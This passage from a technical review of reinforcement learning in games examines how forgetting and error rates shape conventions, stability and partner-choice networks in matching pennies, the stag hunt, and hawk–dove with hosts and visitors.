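For example, suppose players get a payoff of 2 for matching on A, 1 for matching on B and 0 for a mismatch. Solving Pangallo and colleagues' equations for this game shows that the B convention is stable at δ = b/4, where players choose B about 98% of the time. At δ = b/3, the B convention no longer exists, while players in the A convention still choose A more than 99% of the time.

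The opposite happens under Roth–Erev learning, where forgetting can lock players into the worse convention. Faster forgetting under the logit rule keeps the weights small and makes choices less decisive, much as a higher error rate would. Roth–Erev choices depend only on the ratio of the weights, and forgetting lets that ratio become more extreme.

The two versions also differ in what the players know. A reinforcement learner at the B convention never learns what payoff A would have given, but these players do. Pangallo and colleagues show that, without forgetting, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is stable only if players give forgone payoffs less than a certain weight. That weight is 3/4 when mutual cooperators get 3 each and a lone defector gets 4. They do not analyse players who forget and also ignore forgone payoffs, the combination closest to Roth–Erev learning.

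### Where the effect reverses

In the games so far, fast forgetting helped when there was a better pattern for players to find. Matching pennies has no such pattern, because each player can exploit anything the other does regularly. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 1/2. Learners may approach this mixture or cycle around it.

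Pangallo and colleagues show that the effect of forgetting depends on how strongly a new payoff counts. The model multiplies each new payoff by 1 − (1 − δ)(1 − κ), where κ is a number between 0 and 1. At κ = 1, players add the payoff at full strength. At κ = 0, they multiply it by δ, so their weights are averages of past payoffs. For matching pennies with these stakes, the even mixture is stable if

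b · [1 − (1 − δ)(1 − κ)] ≤ √(2δ − δ²)

The table gives the forgetting rates that satisfy this condition.

| b | Payoffs at full strength (κ = 1) | Averaged payoffs (κ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | δ of at least 0.13 | any δ above 0 |
| 1 | only δ = 1 | any δ above 0 |
| 2 | none | δ up to 0.4 |

Slow forgetting causes the trouble in the first column. Old payoffs accumulate and push the weights far apart, so players keep choosing an action long after the other player has adapted. In the second column, the trouble comes from fast forgetting, because each new payoff replaces a large part of the average and players overreact to it.

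For κ between 0 and 1, more forgetting makes the mixture more stable when δ is below κ and less stable when δ is above it. At κ = 0.25 and b = 1.4, for instance, the mixture is stable for δ between about 0.12 and 0.48 and unstable outside that range.

Experiments suggest that people are usually below the reversal point. Camerer and Ho estimated δ to be between 0 and 0.2, and *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) cites estimates of κ from 0.15 to 0.99. If these estimates are right, somewhat faster forgetting would usually help people settle in games like matching pennies. But the estimates come from different games, and the best-fitting values vary widely between games.

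Under Roth–Erev learning, κ makes no difference, because multiplying all payoffs by a constant leaves the ratios of the weights unchanged in the long run. The error rate takes over the stabilising role. Suppose that the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser 0, and that both players' total weights are steady. If u and v are small deviations from one half in the two players' shares of weight on heads, the average dynamics give

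u′ = u + δ · [−ε·u + (1 − ε)·v]

v′ = v + δ · [−ε·v − (1 − ε)·u]

The terms with ε pull both players back towards one half, while the other terms make them circle around it. The deviations shrink if δ · [ε² + (1 − ε)²] < 2ε, or for small rates, if ε is more than about δ/2. This derivation, like the calculation for signalling mistakes, is new here. At δ = 0.01, the players spiral in towards the even mixture if ε is above 0.005 and spiral outwards if it is below. Faster forgetting therefore means that more errors are needed for the players to converge, whereas in the first column of the table above, faster forgetting itself solved the problem. Luck in individual rounds adds further movement, so real play would cluster tightly around one half only if ε were well above δ.

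### Games with many actions

Galla and Farmer looked for similar effects in large games. They gave two players 50 actions each and drew the payoffs at random, varying how closely one player's gain matched the other's loss. Players learned from forgone payoffs and added new payoffs at full strength, with b = 0.01.

When players forgot quickly and the game was close to zero-sum, their strategies converged to a fixed point. When players had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated, their strategies usually never settled. They either cycled regularly or were chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences grew until long-range prediction was impossible. In the most complex cases, an action could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for a long time and then suddenly become likely. Galla and Farmer calculated the boundary between convergence and endless change for very large games and slow learning.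 For a given kind of game, it depends only on the ratio δ/b.

*Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) also reports that memory loss can prevent chaos in games where an option becomes worse as more people choose it.

However, a fixed point may not be a good outcome. If δ is large compared with b, the weights never grow enough to affect choices much, and players settle partly because they are choosing almost at random. Pangallo and colleagues make the same point about matching pennies, where random choice happens to be the equilibrium. In other games, the fixed point can be far from any equilibrium.

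Galla and Farmer think real decisions may well be near or inside the chaotic region, though most of the experiments behind the estimates used small games. Their model removes chance by letting players respond to each other's exact probabilities. Pangallo and colleagues checked this simplification in a two-action game by having players see only one action per round. With chance restored, play was still chaotic wherever the simplified model was chaotic. Where the simplified model converged to a mixture of actions, play fluctuated widely around that mixture, so a modeller looking at a single run could easily mistake a stable fixed point for a failure to settle.

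## Letting players choose their partners

When players can choose their partners, each keeps a second list of weights, updated by the same two equations as the weights for actions. Skyrms and Pemantle began with this second list alone, in two games where every meeting brings a reward and players learn only whom to visit.

Most theories of network formation at the time treated a tie as a link that players either make or break. Skyrms and Pemantle instead model a tie as a probability that changes as players receive payoffs. A fixed network is a special case in which learning has driven the probabilities to 0 or 1. Random mixing, the usual assumption in evolutionary game theory, is another special case. They call it "extremely suspect" because their simulated groups left it almost at once.

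### Two games of making friends

Each round, every player visits one other player. The host always accepts and can receive any number of visitors. In Friends I, the game from the earlier discussion of Pólya's urn, only the visitor gets a payoff, so each player's weights behave like a separate urn. In Friends II, the visitor and host each get a payoff of 1, so being visited also makes a player more likely to return the visit. All weights start at 1.

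| | No forgetting | Forgetting | Forgetting and very rare errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends I (only the visitor is paid) | Each player visits everyone, in random proportions | Each player always visits one host | Each player stays with one host for long periods |
| Friends II (both are paid) | The same, except that X visits Y as often as Y visits X | Pairs and stars | Pairs, plus one star of three if the number of players is odd |

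Without forgetting, the long-run proportions of visits in Friends I can be very uneven. In a group of ten, a player's favourite host ends up with 31% of the player's visits on average and the least favoured with about 1%, compared with 11% each under an even split.

In Friends II the urns affect each other. If two players have weight w on each other, and their total weights are X and Y, then the weight between them grows by w/X + w/Y per round on average. Relative to its size, this weight grows at rate 1/X + 1/Y, which is highest between unpopular players, whose totals are small. This evens out the totals. Once all totals are equal, the two players in any pair visit each other equally often, and every weight grows at the same relative rate, so whatever mixture of weights chance has produced by then tends to persist.

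Forgetting turns these mixtures into fixed habits. In Friends I, each player eventually visits a single host, and because the urns are separate, two players seldom settle on each other. In a group of ten, each player has a 35% chance of ending up with no visitors. The group could form at most five pairs who visit each other, but on average it forms only about 0.5.

In Friends II with forgetting, the group always breaks up into pairs and stars. The members of a pair visit only each other. A star has a centre and at least two outer players. The outer players always visit the centre, and the centre divides its visits among them.

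### Why only pairs and stars last

The proof uses the same idea as lock-in for a single player. During a run of repeated visits, the chance of going back to an old partner shrinks so fast that the players may never return.

Suppose that δ = 0.5 and that four players form two pairs in the first round. Each player's weight on the partner becomes 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, because each has both made and received a visit. The weights on the other two players fall to 0.5 each. In the second round, each player therefore has a 1/3.5, or 29%, chance of visiting someone other than the partner. If all four players keep visiting their partners, this chance falls to 13% in the third round and roughly halves in each round after that.

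These chances have a finite sum, so a player has a positive probability of never straying, here about 54%. The probability that none of the four ever strays is about 9%. If someone does stray, another run can begin, and eventually one of the runs lasts forever.

A tie can fade only if both players have someone else to visit. If B has nobody but A, then B visits A every round and renews the tie, whatever A does. But if A's partners are B and C, and C also has D, then eventually A will happen to visit only B, and C only D, for long enough that the tie between A and C fades. So a tie can last forever only if at least one of its two players has no other partner, and a connected group with only such ties is a pair or a star.

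In Friends II, the centre of a star with three outer players earns 4 per round, one for each visitor and one for its own visit, while each outer player earns 1⅓ on average. In two pairs, everyone would earn 2. The four players earn 8 in total either way, because each of the four visits gives 1 to both the visitor and the host, so a star divides the payoffs unequally without reducing the total.

Stars also appear under a different learning rule, Bush–Mosteller with discounting. Bonacich and Liggett (2003), in *Asymptotics of a matrix valued Markov chain arising in sociology*, used this rule to study people who exchange gifts with probabilities that depend on earlier exchanges. From nearly all starting points, the group converges to a random set of separate stars. Each centre receives all the gifts of its outer members and gives only to them. Skyrms and Pemantle regard the result as closely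 connected to Friends II with forgetting.

Lock-in can take a long time in Friends II when δ is small. Three players, for example, must eventually leave the even mixture for a star, but Pemantle and Skyrms proved that the wait is exponentially long.

### Errors break up large stars

If players occasionally visit someone at random, no arrangement is permanent, so we look for arrangements that are stochastically stable. In Friends I, errors favour no particular arrangement, because a single mistaken visit can start a new habit with any host and all hosts are equally good.

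In Friends II, errors do select among the possible arrangements of players. Skyrms and Pemantle prove that as the error rate goes to zero, with the discount rate held fixed, the players spend nearly all their time in pairs. If the number of players is odd, the one left over joins a pair to form a star of three. They prove this by counting the errors needed to leave each arrangement.

| Arrangement | A single error that can change it | Possible result |
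|---|---|---|
| A star of four or more | One outer player visits another | A new pair, and a star with two fewer members |
| Two stars of three | An outer player visits an outer player of the other star | Three pairs |
| Pairs and one star of three | An outer player visits a member of a pair | Still pairs and one star of three, with different members |
| Pairs only | None | No change |

In a star of four, for example, if one outer player visits another by mistake, both earn 1. They may happen to visit each other again in the next few rounds while the centre keeps visiting the third outer player, which turns the star into two pairs.

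Pairs survive a single error. Suppose A and B are one pair, C and D are another, and A visits C by mistake. B's only partner is still A, and D's is still C, so the original ties are renewed every round and the new tie between A and C fades. Breaking up the pairs takes a second error. If B also visits C by mistake before that tie has faded, A and B may both become regular visitors of C, forming a star of four.

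Large stars therefore dissolve at a rate proportional to ε but form out of pairs at a rate proportional to ε². The share of time that players spend in large stars is roughly proportional to ε and goes to zero as ε does. An outer player in a star learns the payoff from a pair only through a mistake, so the players are not comparing the two and choosing the better one.

The theorem does not give the time this takes, but for small δ the argument about repeated mistakes from "Setting the error rate" gives an estimate. In a star of four, an outer player's total weight is about 4/(3δ). One mistaken visit between two outer players adds 1 to the weight each puts on the other. Before that added weight fades, it leads on average to 1.5 further visits between them, each of which leads to 1.5 more in the same way. Such a chain has about a 58% chance of growing into a lasting tie.

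With ε = 0.001, some outer player in the star visits another by mistake about once in 500 rounds, so the star lasts roughly 900 rounds. In a star of three, a mistake leads to an average of 4/3 further visits, and 45% of mistakes produce a lasting tie. In larger stars, the average number of further visits approaches 2. Large stars are more fragile because their outer players have more opportunities to meet by mistake and are more likely to repeat those meetings.

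### Stag hunters who look for each other

In the games above, every partner is as good as any other. To see whether players can learn to find good partners through reinforcement, Skyrms and Pemantle made half of a group permanent stag hunters and the other half permanent hare hunters. The payoffs come from the two-player stag hunt described earlier, and players learn only whom to visit. Without forgetting, players in the limit visit only those who hunt the same animal as they do.

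A stag hunter earns nothing from a hare hunter, whether it hosts or visits, so its weight on the hare hunter stays at 1 while its weights on other stag hunters grow.

Hare hunters have no such reason to avoid stag hunters, since their payoff from a visit is 0.75 whichever type they visit. They learn to favor other hare hunters through the visits they receive. Once stag hunters stop visiting them, their only visitors are other hare hunters, and they receive 0.75 from each of those visits too. Visits in both directions therefore strengthen a tie between two hare hunters, while only the hare hunter's own visits strengthen its tie to a stag hunter.

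The two types therefore separate at different speeds. With no forgetting, a stag hunter's chance of visiting a given hare hunter shrinks like 1/t after t rounds. Under the average dynamics, a hare hunter's chance of visiting a given stag hunter shrinks more slowly, like t^(−1/2), so it takes 100 times as many rounds to cut that chance tenfold.

Forgetting speeds up both processes. Among hare hunters who mostly visit each other, the weight on a stag hunter shrinks on average by δ/2 per round, so it halves about every 140 rounds at δ = 0.01 and every 14 rounds at δ = 0.1. But faster forgetting also increases the risk that a hare hunter happens to visit the same stag hunter several times in a row and forgets everyone else.

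Pemantle and Skyrms measured this risk in the three-player stag hunt, in which each player picks two others to hunt with, using six stag hunters and six hare hunters. The stag hunters found each other quickly at every discount rate. For δ between 0.1 and 0.5, their chance of calling on a hare hunter fell below half a percent within 50 rounds in all 1,000 trials. At δ = 0.01 this took 100 rounds, and at δ = 0.001 it took 200.

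The hare hunters found each other less reliably. After 10,000 rounds, at least one hare hunter was still meeting a stag hunter in 384 of 1,000 trials at δ = 0.5. The number fell to 217 at δ = 0.4, 74 at δ = 0.3, 6 at δ = 0.2 and 0 at δ = 0.1. A single such hare hunter was enough for a trial to be counted, so most hare hunters may have found each other even at δ = 0.5.

Stranded hare hunters follow one of two patterns. One hare hunter calls on the same two stag hunters forever, or two hare hunters together call on the same stag hunter. The stag hunters get nothing from these hunts, so their weights don't change, and they go on calling on each other as if the visitors did not exist. (Nobody is too busy to hunt, because a player can join any number of trios in a round.)

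A stranded hare hunter still gets a hare from every hunt, so the habit lasts. Other hare hunters bear most of the loss, because they would have earned something from the same invitations. Pemantle and Skyrms call this loss a "societal opportunity cost".

With less forgetting, the hare hunters have more time to benefit from return invitations before a chance run of choices can trap one of them. A moderate δ therefore works best for this game. At δ = 0.1, the stag hunters were together within 50 rounds and no hare hunter was stranded. At δ = 0.5, a hare hunter was stranded in more than a third of trials, though this did not hurt the stag hunters.

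### When hunters can change what they hunt

A model where hunters' roles are fixed can't show whether stag hunting would spread, so Skyrms and Pemantle let players in the two-player game sometimes imitate whichever type was doing better, as in the runs with different starting weights described earlier. They also varied how often players imitated.

When players had a 10% chance of imitating in each round, everyone ended up hunting stag in 22% of trials and hare in 78%. At the 1% chance used in the earlier runs, the figures were 71% and 29%. Under random mixing, hare hunting should usually take over because hare hunters earn more on average at the start. Here, it usually took over when imitation was fast but not when it was slow.

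A calculation not in their papers shows how little time the stag hunters have. In a group of ten with five hunters of each type and starting weights of 1, stag hunters at first direct four ninths of their visits to each other and earn less than the hare hunters. They start to earn more once that share passes about two thirds, which takes about five rounds under the average dynamics.

If each player has a 10% chance per round of imitating, about two of the five stag hunters will have switched to hare by then. The remaining three have fewer possible partners, so they need even longer. If the chance is 1%, probably none of the five will have switched, and from then on imitation favours the stag hunters.

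The time stag hunters need to find each other is proportional to the starting weights. With starting weights of 1,000, what took five rounds now takes more than 5,000, and players who imitate with a probability of 0.01 will nearly all have switched to hare long before then. This agrees with the earlier finding that under 1% of such runs ended with everyone hunting stag. Forgetting did not change the conclusion about slow imitation, because it only helps stag hunters find each other sooner.

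Imitation requires players to see what others earn, which reinforcement learners can't do. In *Learning to Network*, Skyrms and Pemantle therefore also tried a version in which players use their own payoffs to learn both whom to visit and what to hunt. Each payoff adds to two weights, one for the partner and one for the action.

Skyrms and Pemantle started with a group of ten players. Two were confirmed stag hunters, with weights of 100 on stag and 1 on hare, two were confirmed hare hunters with the opposite weights, and six were undecided, with a weight of 1 on each. They varied the starting weights on partners from 0.001 to 10 to change how fast players learned about partners, and ran 10,000 trials of a million rounds for each setting. Low partner weights let the network change quickly and favoured stag hunting, while high ones favoured hare hunting.

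So the effect does not depend on imitation. But it may depend on the mixture of confirmed and undecided players, since the reported results cover only one mixture. A modeller who varies the speed of partner choice should also vary how committed the players are at the start.

The speed at which the network forms largely determines whether the players all end up hunting stag or all end up hunting hare. A list of the game's equilibria would not reveal this. If a strategy consists of both a partner and an action, the pure equilibria are those in which everyone hunts stag or everyone hunts hare, with any pattern of visits.

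### When both players must choose each other

In all these models, a player can visit any other player, who cannot refuse. A model in which two players meet only if they pick each other can produce stars even without forgetting.

Kious and Tarrès (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Social Networks*, analysed a model of this kind in which players forget nothing. In each round, every player picks one neighbour with a probability proportional to the payoffs the two have shared so far, and chance determines which players can communicate. If two players pick each other and both can communicate, they receive a payoff that depends on the pair.

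If a match requires mutual choice, two players with weight w on each other and total weights X and Y pick each other with probability w²/(XY). The tie's growth relative to its size is therefore proportional to w/(XY), so among ties with similar totals the stronger one grows faster. Mutual choice thus amplifies small differences between ties. Friends II without forgetting preserves them, because its relative growth rate is 1/X + 1/Y, which does not depend on w.

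Kious and Tarrès prove that, as long as no player's share of the communication shrinks to zero, the stable patterns consist of pairs and stars. Within a star, every tie must have the same value, which is its payoff times the probability that both players can communicate. Otherwise the centre would drift towards the better ties. Each pattern that meets these conditions has a positive probability of being the outcome. They believe that the process always converges to one of these patterns but could not prove it, because some players' shares might shrink to zero.

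Stars waste opportunities here, unlike in Friends II, because the centre can talk to only one outer player per round. If everyone is always able to communicate, four players in a star have one conversation per round, while the same four in two pairs have two.

This model includes the signalling game as a special case, with states and signals as the players. A pair is a state with its own signal. In Barrett and Zollman's example of partial pooling, one signal covers two states and the third state has two signals. This pattern consists of two stars of three players each, one centred on a signal and the other on a state. Kious and Tarrès's result explains why learners who forget nothing can get stuck in this pattern.

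*Weakly reinforced Pólya urns on countable networks* (2020) describes a similar divide in a network where choices depend on past use raised to a power α. Players use some ties only finitely often when α is above 1, while in many settings every tie keeps a positive share of use when α is below 1. Ordinary Roth–Erev learning is on the boundary, with α = 1, which may be why small changes such as adding forgetting or requiring mutual consent alter its outcomes so much.

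In *Coevolutionary networks of reinforcement-learning agents*, Kianercy and Galstyan (2013) let players learn actions and partners together, again with ties that yield a payoff only if both players choose them. The players use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each option's payoff, and a logit choice rule with a "temperature" T. At T = 0, players always take the option they rate highest, and a higher T makes them explore more. Each player uses the same action with every partner. Kianercy and Galstyan analyze the average dynamics.

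Without exploration, the stable outcomes were again stars. Smaller stars appeared more often in simulations because fewer starting points led to large ones. A network in which everyone was equally connected was unstable. Players always ended up with pure strategies, even in games with a mixed equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, connected players all defected, so choosing partners did not produce cooperation in this model.

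The result also depends on the payoff an isolated player receives. If it is higher than the payoff from playing, the players end up choosing partners who do not choose them back, and nobody plays. Adding a constant to every payoff in the game can therefore change the network, as it can change choices under Roth–Erev learning.

With enough exploration, the even network becomes stable. The critical temperature for three players can be calculated from Kianercy and Galstyan's formulas. If isolated players earn nothing, it is about 0.38 in their prisoner's dilemma, where two defectors get 2 each, and about 1.0 in their coordination game, where two players get 6 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Higher payoffs make players more strongly favor a partner who chooses them back, so it takes more exploration to keep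 everyone connected.

Kianercy and Galstyan report a critical temperature of 0.36 for players' actions in the coordination game. In an even network, players can settle on either stag or hare when T is below 0.36. Above it, only the stag convention remains, and just above it players hunt stag about 98% of the time, but the network is still unstable. When T is high enough to stabilise the network, players hunt stag only about 64% of the time, so many hunts fail.

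These temperatures do not translate into values of ε. The critical T rises with the payoffs. It does not depend on how fast players learn, because the average dynamics leave out chance. For Roth–Erev learners in Friends I and II, the speed of learning matters but the size of the payoffs does not.

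## Hawk–dove with partner choice and the four families of outcome

The players in the last section either learned only whom to visit or used the same action with every partner. Foley and colleagues let hawk–dove players learn whom to visit and also act differently at home than when visiting. These players can avoid fights by following a convention or by choosing whom they meet. Which they end up doing depends largely on whether they forget and whether they make errors.

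### Three lists of weights

In each round, every player visits one other player. In a population of N, a player therefore has one meeting as a visitor and between 0 and N − 1 as a host. The host and visitor choose their actions independently. The visitor then adds its payoff to two weights, one for the action it took as a visitor and one for the host it visited. The host adds its payoff only to the weight for the action it took as a host. Foley and colleagues explain that this is because individuals can control whom they visit but not who visits them.

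A tie therefore depends only on what the visitor earns, as in Friends I. Here, though, that payoff depends on how both players act.

Players update the relevant weights once per meeting. A host with 19 visitors every round updates its hosting weights 19 times per round, so at δ = 0.01 it reaches the half-life of 69 updates in less than four rounds. A host with no visitors doesn't update these weights, so it keeps the habits it had when the visits stopped.

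Each action starts with a weight of 1. A player's starting weights on possible partners add up to 19 whatever the population size, so each partner starts at 1 in a population of 20 and at just under 0.01 in a population of 2,000. Fixing the total keeps the speed of learning similar in large and small populations.

Players therefore learn how to act faster than they learn whom to visit, at least at first. If a visitor in a group of 20 plays hawk in the first round and earns 1, its chance of playing hawk on its next visit rises from 50% to 67%, while its chance of returning to the same host rises only from 5% to 10%. A few lucky rounds can give players strong habits of play before they form strong ties to particular hosts.

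Foley and colleagues simulated populations of 20 to 2,000 players for a million rounds each. The results they present in detail use δ = 0.01, with an error rate of 0, 0.001 or 0.01.

### Four ways to avoid a fight

In the earlier example, a dove earns 0.2 against a hawk and 0.6 against another dove. In the mixed equilibrium, 4/9 of meetings are fights and players average 1/3 per meeting. Under either convention, there are no fights and players average 0.6.

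The ownership and host–guest conventions avoid fights through the players' roles alone. The other two families avoid them partly through the ties between players. In the network solution, one player becomes a hub that always plays dove, and the others always play hawk and visit only the hub. In the hybrid solution, a few hubs play dove at home and hawk when they visit each other, while everyone else plays hawk in both roles and visits the hubs.

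The table shows what these patterns would look like with 20 players and no errors. The hybrid has two hubs with equal numbers of visitors.

| Family | At home | Away | Expected visitors | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership convention | All hawk | All dove | About 1 each | 1.2 on average |
| Host–guest convention | All dove | All hawk | About 1 each | 1.2 on average |
| Network solution | Hub dove, others hawk | Hub dove, others hawk | 19 for the hub | Hub 4, others 1, plus 1 for the player the hub visits |
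| Hybrid solution | Hubs dove, others hawk | All hawk | 10 for each hub, 0 for others | Hubs 3, others 1 |

The group earns 24 per round in every row, because each of the 20 meetings pairs a hawk with a dove and pays 1.2 in total. The families differ only in how they divide the payoffs, so the total can't explain why learners reach one more often than another. With these payoffs, the group would also earn 24 if everyone always played dove, but that is not an equilibrium, because any player could earn 1 instead of 0.6 per meeting by switching to hawk.

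All but a very few of the runs by Foley and colleagues were close to one of the four families by the millionth round, and none ended at the mixed equilibrium.

### Classifying a finished run

To classify a run, a modeller needs three numbers for each player: the probability of playing hawk at home, the probability of playing hawk away, and the expected number of visitors. The modeller can calculate all three from the final weights.

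The modeller also needs a cut-off for classifying players. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same model but lets stronger players win fights. It counts a player as a pure hawk if the player has at least a 0.8 chance of playing hawk in each role, and it reports similar results with cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.9.

The same cut-off can be used to identify all four families. If everyone has at most a 0.2 chance of playing hawk at home and at least a 0.8 chance away, the run has reached the host–guest convention. The reverse pattern is the ownership convention. If most players are pure hawks and receive almost no visitors, the run is a network solution when the popular host is a single pure dove, and a hybrid when several popular hosts play dove at home and hawk away.

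Counting meetings instead of players can be misleading, because a high share of meetings between a hawk visitor and a dove host doesn't show that the population follows the host–guest convention. Every meeting is of this kind in both the host–guest convention and the hybrid solution. In the network solution, 19 of the 20 meetings are, and the exception is the hub's own visit.

Players without visitors are the hardest to classify. In a hybrid they are supposed to play hawk at home, but with no visitors they earn nothing from doing so. Some may have stopped receiving visitors when their chance of playing hawk was still 60%, and without errors it will stay there. A strict cut-off would leave such a run unclassified even though its meetings fit the hybrid exactly. It makes sense to apply the cut-off only to hosts with some minimum number of visitors and to report the home behaviour of the others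 separately.

### Outcomes by setting

| Setting | Usual outcome |
|---|---|
| Partner choice, forgetting, no errors | Hybrid solution |
| Partner choice, forgetting and errors | Host–guest convention |
| Partner choice, no forgetting | Described as qualitatively similar |
| Random partners | Each convention about half the time |
| Hosts and visitors both update their ties | Network solution |

With forgetting but no errors (δ = 0.01, ε = 0), Foley and colleagues almost always found stable hybrids. A player soon forgets the hosts and actions it has stopped using. A partner weight of 1 that gets no reinforcement falls below one billionth in about 2,100 rounds, so most of a million-round run happens after players have forgotten their alternatives.

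Hybrids are probably more common than pure network solutions because a hub can't visit itself and so has to visit another player. In the early rounds it tries many hosts. If one of them plays dove, the hub earns more there than it would from a hawk, so it keeps visiting that host.

Averaged over ten such runs in a population of 1,000, a few players had far more visitors than a random network would produce. Foley and colleagues compare these uneven networks to real social networks. At one point they attribute the unevenness to learning "without discounting", but the runs they plot have δ = 0.01 and no errors, so they probably meant "without errors".

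When players who forget also make errors, at a rate of 0.001 or 0.01, the host–guest convention is the usual result and most hubs disappear. Foley and colleagues searched nearly the whole range of hawk–dove payoffs with 20 players and δ = ε = 0.01. The host–guest convention was by far the most common outcome wherever hosts and visitors had the same payoffs.

They show the frequencies as shades on a map and don't give an overall percentage. In a similar case in *Avoiding the bullies*, where the stronger player earned only 0.2 from a fight, about 90% of final meetings were host–guest, even when players learned about partners more slowly than about actions. This is a share of meetings, so it could include some hybrids.

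Random starting weights on the actions made the host–guest convention even more common, probably because some hosts then favour dove from the first round and visitors can find them before the other hosts have learned anything.

**No forgetting.** Foley and colleagues say their results also represent learning without discounting, but they don't report those runs separately. Those runs should differ in at least one way. Suppose a hub never forgets and earns 0.2 per visit. After t rounds, its partner weights total about 0.2t, so it visits a host with a weight of 1 with probability 5/t. Between rounds 1,000 and 1,000,000, it would visit each such host about 34 times even without errors. A hub that forgets would almost certainly never visit them. Hubs that don't forget should therefore keep finding dove hosts, and error-free hybrids should be less permanent.

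As a control, Foley and colleagues had players pick a host at random each round but still learn how to act in each role. With equal payoffs for hosts and visitors, the runs split evenly between the two conventions. They ran 1,000 simulations for each set of payoffs, so this result is fairly precise. *Avoiding the bullies* reports the same even split with different payoffs. Learning to act by role is therefore enough to produce a convention, and the preference for host–guest comes from partner choice.

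In another version, with symmetric updating, hosts update their ties and actions in the same way as visitors, and the usual result is a single dove hub. The two conventions depend on players learning separate habits for hosting and visiting.

### How partner choice breaks the tie

The even split, and its disappearance when players choose partners, result from two thresholds. With payoffs of 0.2 and 0.6, a visitor does better playing hawk if the hosts it meets play dove more than a third of the time. A host does better playing dove if its visitors play hawk more than two thirds of the time.

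At the start, everyone plays each action half the time, so hawk is better in both roles. Hosts and visitors both move towards playing hawk two thirds of the time, which is the mixed equilibrium, but this equilibrium is unstable. If visitors play hawk slightly more than two thirds of the time, hosts learn to play dove, which makes hawk even better for visitors, and the population moves towards the host–guest convention. If visitors play hawk slightly less than that, the population moves towards the ownership convention.

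The article doesn't calculate the speed of this movement, but the average dynamics imply that a small lean in either direction grows by about 0.4δ of its size per round. At δ = 0.01, the lean doubles about every 170 rounds, so it isn't surprising that no run was still at the mixed equilibrium after a million rounds. With random partners, the lean is equally likely to go either way.

With partner choice, visitors go where they earn most. Near the mixed equilibrium, a visitor averages 0.33 from a typical host but 0.47 from a host that plays dove half the time. The visitor's weight on the second host grows, again doubling in about 170 rounds at first. Visitors therefore meet dove more often than if they visited everyone equally, which pushes them towards playing hawk.

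Hosts would benefit just as much from meeting more doves, but they can't choose their visitors. This one-sided freedom favours the host–guest convention, but only while the population is undecided. If nearly all hosts have already learned to play hawk through luck in the early rounds, visitors can find almost no dove hosts, and the ownership convention can survive.

### From a hub to a convention

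Some populations find the host–guest convention directly, but Foley and colleagues report that most develop hubs first. The account below follows their description of the path and adds this report's estimates of how long each step takes. The estimates assume 20 players, δ = 0.01 and payoffs of 0.2 and 0.6, and use the methods for small δ from "Setting the error rate".

**A host becomes a hub.** One host happens to play dove more often than the others. Visitors earn more there, so they return, and they learn to play hawk, which earns them 1 instead of 0.6. Against them, the host earns 0.2 by playing dove and nothing by playing hawk. The more visitors it has, the faster it learns to play dove every time.

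**Other hosts learn dove through mistaken visits.** Once everyone visits the hub, the other hosts receive visitors almost only by mistake. With ε = 0.01, that happens to each of them about once in 100 rounds. Of the 19 players who might come by mistake, 18 play hawk and only the hub plays dove. A host in this position averages 0.22 per visit from dove and 0.05 from hawk, so it gradually learns to play dove. (A host that the dove hub visits regularly is an exception, and learns hawk.)

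The time this takes depends on how firmly the host had learned hawk before its visitors left. If the host still sometimes plays dove, it earns something from the next few mistaken visits. If it has given up dove, it can learn only when a visitor comes by mistake and the host also plays dove by mistake. The chance of both is ε²/2 per round, or once in 20,000 rounds at ε = 0.01 and once in two million rounds at ε = 0.001. Fights don't speed this up, because they shrink both weights at the same rate.

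**The hub finds another dove host.** At ε = 0.01, the hub visits any given host by mistake about once in 1,900 rounds. More than 27 half-lives pass between such visits, so by the next one the hub retains only about five billionths of the payoff from the last. A single mistaken visit therefore has to start the tie, because repeated visits are too far apart to build it up gradually.

A single mistaken visit grows into a lasting tie about 94% of the time. The hub has been earning 0.2 by playing dove against hawk hosts, and it now earns 0.6. This payoff leads to three more visits on average before it fades.

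The hub can also use any host that plays dove. If a fraction g of the others play dove at home, the hub finds one by mistake every 1/(gε) rounds on average. With g = 1/4, this takes 400 rounds at ε = 0.01 and 4,000 at ε = 0.001. The wait doesn't depend on population size. With 2,000 players and ε = 0.01, the hub visits a given host by mistake only once in about 200,000 rounds, but there are 100 times as many dove hosts as with 20 players. This may be why Foley and colleagues saw the same pattern in populations of all sizes.

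**The hub learns to play hawk as a visitor.** If the hub still has some weight on hawk as a visitor, it soon discovers that hawk earns 1 from its new host instead of the usual 0.6. Otherwise it has to try hawk by mistake, which it does about once in 200 visits at ε = 0.01. About 68% of these mistakes lead to a lasting change, so the hub typically needs about 300 rounds to start the switch. It then plays dove as a host and hawk as a visitor.

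Everyone now plays hawk as a visitor, so any other host that receives visitors also learns to play dove, like the hub. A visitor gets a payoff of 1 from any of these hosts, the same as from the hub. Visitors then have no reason to prefer the hub or to leave it, so without errors they would stay.

With errors, visitors leave the hub slowly. Each visitor starts with more than an even share of its weight on the hub. When all hosts give the same payoff, this excess shrinks on average by a fraction δε per round, so it halves every 6,900 rounds at ε = 0.01 and every 69,000 rounds at ε = 0.001. A hub with 19 visitors would drop to two after about 29,000 rounds in the first case and 290,000 in the second.

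The simulations with partner choice in *Avoiding the bullies* provide a check on the first of these figures. Visits were most concentrated around round 5,000, the networks were clearly uneven between about rounds 2,000 and 50,000, and the hubs disappeared once the convention was established. This timing is close to the estimate for ε = 0.01, although those runs used a payoff of 0.4 for dove against hawk and many included unequal fighters.

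The hub ends up worse off, earning about 1.2 per round under the convention, down from 4 in the network solution. Its switch to hawk as a visitor was profitable, but it loses nearly all its visitors when other hosts become equally attractive. The rule gives it no way to foresee or prevent this.

If ε = 0, the process can stop at any point where the next step requires a mistake. A group may get stuck after two or three hubs have found each other but before the other hosts have learned to play dove. This is the hybrid solution, in which the group has in effect stopped partway to the host–guest convention.

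### Even visitor numbers and even visits

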